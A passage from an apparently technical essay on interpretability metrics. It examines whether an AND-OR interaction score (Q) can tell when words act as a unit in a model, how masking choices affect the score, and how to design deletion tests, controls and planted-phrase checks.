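Whether a short description exists also depends on how the inputs are masked. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* lists three conditions under which a network has few AND effects. The network must not encode extremely large interactions, its average confidence must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence must stay fairly stable under masking. The last two conditions concern the network's response to masked inputs, so masking words differently could change whether they hold.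 Anyone who reports a high Q should therefore repeat the calculation with a second kind of masking and say how the software chose among equally sparse splits.

Scale is also a limit, since every experiment with Q on real inputs used ten variables. *SPEX*, by Kang, Butler and colleagues, reports that earlier methods for measuring interactions can handle only about 20 inputs. Sparse methods such as SPEX can handle many more. They could remove noise from Q, but they could also drop many weak partial interactions whose combined effect matters, which would make a group look more like a unit than it is.

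### Separating unity from importance

A group of words can have a large effect on a model's output without being a unit. For example, two words might each add 5 points whatever else is present. Another pair might add a hundredth of a point, but only when both words are present. A test of total importance should rank the first pair far above the second, while a test of unit faithfulness should rank the second pair far above the first.

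The usual deletion test, which masks the top-ranked inputs, measures importance. To test for a unit, one has to mask the members separately as well as together and compare the results. This table shows how much the output falls from the complete input for four simple models, along with Q under the sparsest split:

| Model | Mask variable 1 | Mask variable 2 | Mask both | Q of {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
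| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The column for masking both variables measures the pair's importance, and the pattern across the columns shows how the model uses the pair. When the variables work only together, masking either one causes the same drop as masking both. When they contribute separately, the drops from masking each one add up to the drop from masking both. When each can replace the other, masking only one has no effect.

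Q gives the same perfect score to the first two models, which treat the pair in opposite ways. Whether synonyms such as "boring" and "disappointing" form a unit depends partly on how a unit is defined. The model responds to the two words as a single signal, but it still responds when one of them is missing, so it's hard to argue that it uses them together. As with the whole-group share, reporting the AND and OR parts separately would show which case applies.

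For the four words "raining cats and dogs", the deletion comparison takes six runs of the model: one with the complete sentence, four with a single word masked and one with all four masked. Most of these inputs also stay close to real sentences. Unlike interaction effects, which cover every context, the comparison covers only the one in which every other word is present. It therefore misses words that work as a unit only when some other word is missing.

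Neither approach can show that a group is complete. If the model responds only to the full phrase, masking "raining" changes the output as much as masking "raining cats", so the shorter group passes the deletion test. It also has a Q of 1, as does every other part of the phrase. Finding the boundary requires adding neighbouring words one at a time and checking whether the larger group still behaves as a unit.

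Differences in importance between the comparison groups can also distort a test. Q is a ratio, so doubling every effect leaves it unchanged, but only if the effects are well above the noise. Two unimportant words have small effects, so noise pulls their Q towards the chance level, about 0.5 for a pair. A comparison between emotional phrases and random words may therefore reflect the difference in importance. The control groups should match the phrases in number of words, in how close together the words are in the sentence, and in how much the output falls when the whole group is masked.

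A test with planted phrases would have a known answer, like the experiment with 20 functions, but would use a real language model. A researcher could add two invented words to the training reviews so that they signal a positive review only when both appear. Two other invented words would each add to the positive signal separately, with the strengths set so that both pairs matter equally overall. After checking that the model had learned both rules, the researcher could test whether Q distinguishes the two pairs, and whether it still does with other splits and masking methods. Quanshi Zhang helped develop the AND-OR method and co-wrote both Go studies, so the result would be more convincing if another team ran the test.
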